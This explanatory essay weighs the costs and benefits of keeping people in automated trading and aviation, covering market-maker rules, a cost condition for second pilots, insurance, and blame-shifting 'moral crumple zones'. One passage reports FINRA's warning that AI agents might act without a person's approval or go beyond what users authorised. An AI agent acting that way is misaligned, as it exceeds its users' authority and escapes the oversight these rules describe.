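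People on the floor act as a backup. *Trading Loses 'Color'* (Flanagan, 2020) reports that on the first day of the floor's closure, the NYSE's chief operating officer, Michael Blaugrund, said a human market maker would no longer be there to step in if an algorithm couldn't open a stock. SIFMA also understood that the electronic auctions left more closing orders unfilled. Market makers had previously been able to fill such orders by hand. These services are useful, but losing them usually meant a delay or an unfilled order.

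NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) provides some evidence from less ordinary events, the auctions that reopen single stocks after five-minute pauses. Market makers had worked remotely from December 28, 2020, to January 22, 2021. After they returned to the floor, reopening prices were closer to the average price over the two minutes after the auction.

This is close to the right test, because a pause gives a person time to think. But the researchers had no control group, and the market became more volatile just as the market makers returned. They also measured each pricing error as a percentage of the stock's price range that day. If the range doubles while the error stays the same in dollars, the percentage halves, so the auctions could look better even if nobody had improved them.

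McCrank reported that when Cboe closed its options floor in 2020, some customers couldn't complete their riskiest and most complex orders electronically. Cboe planned to reopen the floor, but also to introduce software that would handle more of those orders. People may therefore keep an advantage in complex trades only until someone builds better software.

### What supervisors have to do

After the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers with access to US markets to control the risks of that access. A broker must have systems designed to block orders that are obviously wrong or duplicated, or that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

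The rule leaves the fastest decisions to software, while people choose the limits, test the controls and take responsibility for them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first penalty under the rule (SEC, 2013). The case also shows that a signed certification can be a weak safeguard. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that he should have certified that its controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar mistake.

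The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, also requires people to qualify and register as securities traders if they are mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms or supervise that work day to day. This can include programmers who have never placed a trade.

EU rules that took effect in 2018 describe the supervisor's job in more detail. Investment firms must have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm before the firm uses it. While an algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge of it and an independent risk team must monitor it. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill switch or be in constant contact with someone who does.

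The monitoring system must also raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average pace, the firm would have built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in that time. If a supervisor then took a minute to understand the alert and press the kill switch, the total would have reached about $160 million. That is far less than $6.65 billion, but far more than an automatic limit would have allowed.

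These rules also cover much of the trading that AI agents do. The EU defines algorithmic trading to include any system that sets the details of orders with little or no human involvement, whatever software it uses. The US rule applies when customers direct their own trading through a broker, so it should also cover an oversized order from a retail account run by an AI agent. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't list trading as a high-risk use.

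In its annual oversight report in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without a person's approval or go beyond what the user had authorised. It suggested that brokers consider where a person should approve an agent's actions, keep track of what agents do and restrict what they can do. This guidance created no new legal duties.

Even with strict limits on each account, 100,000 agents running on the same model could misread the same news and all sell at once, each within its limit. The supervisor of any single account would see nothing unusual. A broker could look for the pattern across all its customers, and a circuit breaker could stop the fall in price, but someone would still have to work out why the agents had sold before letting them trade again.

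## What a retained person costs, and when the cost is justified

Someone who can work out why 100,000 AI agents sold at once is worth having on the day it happens, but the broker also has to pay that person on all the days when it doesn't. Airlines have the same problem with a second pilot. One condition combines the two arguments for keeping people, reassurance and the handling of unforeseen failures. An employer should keep the person if

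R + (s − e)L > C

R is the extra revenue from customers who find the person reassuring, and C is what the person costs. L is the size of the loss, s is the chance that the person prevents a loss the automation would have let happen, and e is the chance that the person causes a loss the automation would have avoided. For an airline, R, C, s and e are measured per flight.

Both s and e depend on the automation that the employer would install instead. So does C, which is the cost of keeping the person minus the cost of replacing them. If an airline removes a pilot who costs $600 a flight and spends $400 a flight on ground staff to replace him, C is $200 a flight.

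### A flight with 150 passengers

Suppose a second pilot costs $600 on a flight with 150 passengers, all of whom would die in a crash. To compare deaths with wages, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that value for analyses with a 2025 base year. For 150 passengers, the total is about $2.1 billion, excluding the crew, the aircraft and anyone on the ground.

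If passengers don't care how many pilots there are, the second pilot is worth keeping when s − e is more than $600 divided by $2.1 billion, which means he has to prevent more than one crash per 3.5 million flights, after subtracting any he causes. If he has no effect on safety, he is worth keeping when passengers would pay an average of $4 each to have him there. The two benefits can also add up to justify his cost. If passengers would pay $1.50 each, he has to prevent one crash per 5.6 million flights, again after subtracting any he causes, to cover the other $375.

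Adding what passengers would pay for a second pilot to the safety benefit can count the same benefit twice. Someone who values her own life at the official rate would pay about $4 to avoid a 1-in-3.5-million chance of dying. If she pays $4 because she correctly believes the second pilot reduces her risk by that much, her payment is already the value of the safety benefit. A regulator should therefore include in R only the comfort that passengers get beyond the real reduction in risk. An airline can count both, because it earns money from ticket sales and separately saves money by avoiding crashes.

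Airlines had one fatal accident per 5.8 million flights in 2024, so one extra crash per 3.5 million flights would be a large increase. Safety alone would justify the second pilot's $600 cost only if removing him raised the fatal accident rate to about 2.7 times its present level, or higher if some people survived the extra crashes. A smaller crew could therefore pass this test while being clearly less safe. The European regulator's standard, an equivalent level of safety, is much stricter because it doesn't count the money saved.

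### Using current pay

$600 is low for US airlines. In 2024 they spent $35.23 on pilots and cabin crew for each minute between leaving one gate and reaching the next, according to Airlines for America's *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025). The trade group took the number from airlines' filings with the government. ATI estimates that pilots account for 67% of crew costs on an aircraft with two pilots and three cabin crew. At that share, each pilot costs about $11.80 a minute, or $1,400 on a two-hour flight.

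This figure is probably too high for a second pilot, because first officers earn less than captains. Wage data also suggest a lower cost. US airline pilots earned an average of $288,650 in May 2025, according to official data in Wagedex's *Airline Pilots, Copilots, and Flight Engineers Salary*. If a pilot flies 700 hours a year, that is $6.90 a minute, or about $800 for two hours, before pensions, training and hotels. The FAA also warns analysts that average costs may differ from incremental ones. An airline that removes a pilot from one flight still pays that pilot's salary, and saves money only when it can employ fewer pilots.

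At $1,400, the second pilot has to prevent one crash per 1.5 million flights, or passengers have to pay about $9 each.

Employing first officers also helps train future captains, a benefit the condition leaves out. First officers learn to be captains by flying with one, and Harris asks how pilots would get that experience at an airline where everyone flies alone. If the airline had to train captains another way, the cost would reduce its saving.

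### Small aircraft, freighters and a trading desk

Whether a pilot's cost is justified depends on the number of people on board. On a 19-seat aircraft, a $600 pilot costs each passenger $32, and a crash that kills all 19 is a loss of $270 million. To justify the cost, the pilot would have to prevent at least one crash per 450,000 flights. Regulators already let one pilot fly some small aircraft, which this condition justifies even if the risk is somewhat higher.

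A cargo flight has no passengers to reassure, so R is zero. Suppose a crash kills the one remaining pilot and destroys an aircraft and freight worth $86 million, for a total loss of about $100 million.

| Flight | Loss in a crash | Cost of second pilot | Safety alone justifies the pilot at one crash prevented per | Reassurance alone does so at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 passengers | $2.1 billion | $600 | 3.5 million flights | $4 each |
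| 150 passengers, two hours at US crew costs | $2.1 billion | $1,400 | 1.5 million flights | $9 each |
| 19 passengers | $270 million | $600 | 450,000 flights | $32 each |
| Cargo | $100 million | $600 | 170,000 flights | – |

Airliners have about one accident of any kind per 880,000 flights. Safety alone would justify the cost of a second cargo pilot only if flying with one pilot raised that rate about sixfold and every added accident destroyed the aircraft. Freight is therefore the obvious place to start with smaller crews.

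But a cargo plane crash can also kill people who are not on board. The FedEx crew at Austin were flying freight when they avoided a passenger jet. If one in 20 of the crashes that a second pilot prevents would have killed 150 people on another aircraft, the average loss per crash roughly doubles. He then has to prevent only one crash per 340,000 flights to justify his cost, though that is still hard to do.

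Suppose a human supervisor on a market-making desk costs $400,000 a year. Preventing one loss the size of Knight Capital's $460 million every 1,150 years would justify her salary. However, an automatic limit could have stopped Knight's orders within a second, so little of that loss counts towards s. If good limits leave her only $5 million losses to prevent, she has to prevent one every twelve and a half years. The calculation should also include the chance that she makes things worse, as Knight's staff did when they spread the fault to seven healthy servers.

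The condition for traders also needs a term for the value of the information they exchange in ordinary trading. If the desk trades $500 million of shares a day, her salary comes to 32 cents for every $100,000 traded. A tiny improvement in the desk's prices would cover that, but it could easily be too small for the firm to detect. A financial adviser is a simpler case because nearly everything depends on R, and clients reveal at least part of R by paying the fee.

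### Published estimates of the saving

The best-known estimate comes from UBS, which said in 2017 that pilotless aircraft could save up to $35 billion a year. Swissinfo reported that UBS thought pilots cost the industry $31 billion a year and their training another $3 billion. The estimated saving is therefore about as large as the total cost of pilots and their training, and appears to leave little money for the remote pilots UBS expected to work on the ground.

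Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so $34 billion comes to about $840 a flight, or $420 for each pilot. That is below the US figures above, as one would expect from a worldwide estimate made before recent pay rises.

Other estimates vary widely. Bouchard and Baggioni, of the consultancy Oliver Wyman, put the possible saving from autonomous flight as high as $110 billion a year. If UBS's estimate of pilot costs was right, more than two-thirds of that saving would have to come from something other than pilots.

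Harris cites two estimates of the savings from removing one of the two pilots, 2–3% of the cost of a flight from one study and about 4% from the pilots' union ALPA, which has no interest in exaggerating them. He also cites an estimate of $1.25 million to $4.38 million per aircraft over 25 years, based on the Boeing 737-300, or only $50,000 to $175,000 a year. But an airline that removed five of the ten or so pilots it employs per aircraft would save $1.4 million a year in wages alone, at current average US pay. The 737-300 estimate may be lower because it uses old wages or allows for the cost of replacing the pilots.

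Replacing first officers with staff on the ground could use up the whole saving. One proposal is for "harbour pilots", who would work on the ground and help aircraft into and out of one airport, as marine pilots do with ships. Harris calculated that a single low-cost airline at a British regional airport would need six on each of three shifts to handle 132 take-offs and landings a day. Each flight needs help with both take-off and landing, so the 18 shifts would cover the equivalent of 66 flights, or 0.27 of a shift per flight. A first officer who makes four short flights a day spends 0.25 of a shift on each. The airline would therefore need about as many harbour pilots as the first officers it had removed, and would save money only if it paid them less or shared them with other airlines.

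The most recent official assessment is the economic chapter of the 2025 European study. Rutten and colleagues examined each of an airline's costs, from fuel and airport charges to maintenance and insurance, to see what would change if one pilot could fly alone during the cruise (eMCO). They found most costs would stay the same. The airline would need new procedures and more training, and the aircraft would need systems to detect an incapacitated pilot, keep the workload manageable and brief the returning pilot.

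They gave no estimate of the saving because they expected none under current rules. Long flights carry extra pilots because the law limits how long each pilot may be on duty. Under those limits, letting one pilot sleep doesn't allow the airline to send fewer pilots. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators planned to relax the limits. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, suspects that longer duty hours are one of the industry's aims. Unless the limits change, C for these flights is zero or less, and an airline would have no financial reason to adopt eMCO, however safe it was.

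### Who pays and who bears the loss

An airline and the public can reach different answers from the same condition because they bear different losses. The $2.1 billion is mostly what passengers would pay to stay alive. The airline loses an aircraft, pays compensation and sells fewer tickets afterwards. Suppose this costs the airline and its insurers $500 million. For them, a pilot who costs $600 per flight is worth keeping only if he prevents at least one crash per 830,000 flights, compared with one per 3.5 million for society. If he prevents one per two million, the airline can save money by removing him, even though the public should want to keep him.

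Insurance widens the gap if premiums don't depend on crew size. An airline that bears only $100 million of the loss would keep the pilot only if he prevented at least one crash per 170,000 flights. If the insurer raises the premium to match the added risk, the airline must again weigh the whole $500 million. To do that, the insurer would need to know how much risk a smaller crew adds, and fatal accidents are too rare for a few years of claims to show it. UBS expected insurance to get cheaper without pilots, according to Business Jet Traveler's *UBS*.

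Criminal fines hardly affect the calculation, at least in France. In September 2026 a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair €225,000, the maximum, for involuntary manslaughter in a 2014 crash that killed 116 people, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). That is about €1,900 per death. Air France and Airbus received the same fine for Flight 447. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) described those penalties as symbolic, but the expected damage to both companies' reputations as significant.

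If passengers will pay more for the reassurance of two pilots, an airline has a reason to keep both even if it would bear little of the loss from a crash. But passengers can see only that the pilots are there, so they will pay more for the pilots' presence than for their training.

There is little direct evidence that financial pressure makes European airlines less safe. A 2026 study by the European regulator found no direct systemic link between socio-economic factors and poor safety, according to the European Transport Workers' Federation's *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns*. The regulator acknowledged that its incident data capture such factors poorly. The law also sets the minimum crew, so the finding can't show what airlines would do if they could choose the crew size themselves.

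A law that requires two pilots prevents airlines from ignoring the losses that passengers would bear, but it is a blunt remedy because it applies to freighters as well as full passenger jets.

In trading, a firm whose software goes wrong often loses its own money, as Knight did, so it has a strong reason to pay for supervision. That reason is weaker when the losses fall on other investors, as many did in the flash crash. Firms may also employ too few floor traders because much of the benefit goes to others. If people on the floor narrow spreads, investors pay less to trade, but market makers earn less on each share and still have to pay the traders' wages.

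### People kept to take the blame

A firm may also keep people it doesn't need if they take blame that would otherwise fall on the firm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared them to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple and absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system they could barely control fails, which protects the system's reputation.

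Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447. For decades, US rules have made the captain "directly responsible" for an aircraft, while software has taken over more of the flying. Regulators certify an autopilot if, when it disengages, it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. On Flight 447 the danger came from the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which certification didn't cover. The autopilot had worked as certified, so the pilots were the only part of the system that seemed to have failed. Elish found that American news reports led with the crew's confusion, and that one didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem.

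Air France and Airbus had blamed pilot error for the crash, but an appeal court convicted both companies in 2026 and held them solely responsible. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies are appealing against the conviction. The ruling suggests that a crew may not protect a company from blame permanently. It doesn't refute Elish, who was writing more about public perceptions than legal liability and expected people to blame the operator mainly immediately after an accident.

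Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had traced the overdoses to the manufacturer before the public heard about them.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams, points out that safety researchers have studied this kind of blame since the 1980s. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds a legal motive for blaming the nearest operator, who is often the easiest person to sue but often not the most at fault.

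An operator can still deserve some of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off. Elish describes how attention quickly turned to the driver. *What's my role?* (2024) concludes that the driver was to blame for not watching the road, and that Uber had failed to check whether she was paying attention.

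Having someone to blame is probably worth too little to airlines to explain why they keep two pilots. Suppose blaming the crew saves an airline $100 million after a crash, and fatal crashes happen once in five million flights. The benefit is then $20 a flight, far less than a pilot costs. Blaming an employee also seldom gets an employer out of paying compensation, since courts generally hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. Aircraft manufacturers have more to gain from blaming the crew, because they don't pay the pilots' wages. But manufacturers are the ones proposing smaller crews, and even a single pilot could be blamed.

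The motive is more likely to matter when the person costs the firm almost nothing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and gets the blame if she misses a dangerous recommendation. The hospital already employs her, and the chatbot's developer pays nothing for the checking. If she has too little time to check the advice properly, s is close to zero, and the arrangement protects the developer but not the patient.
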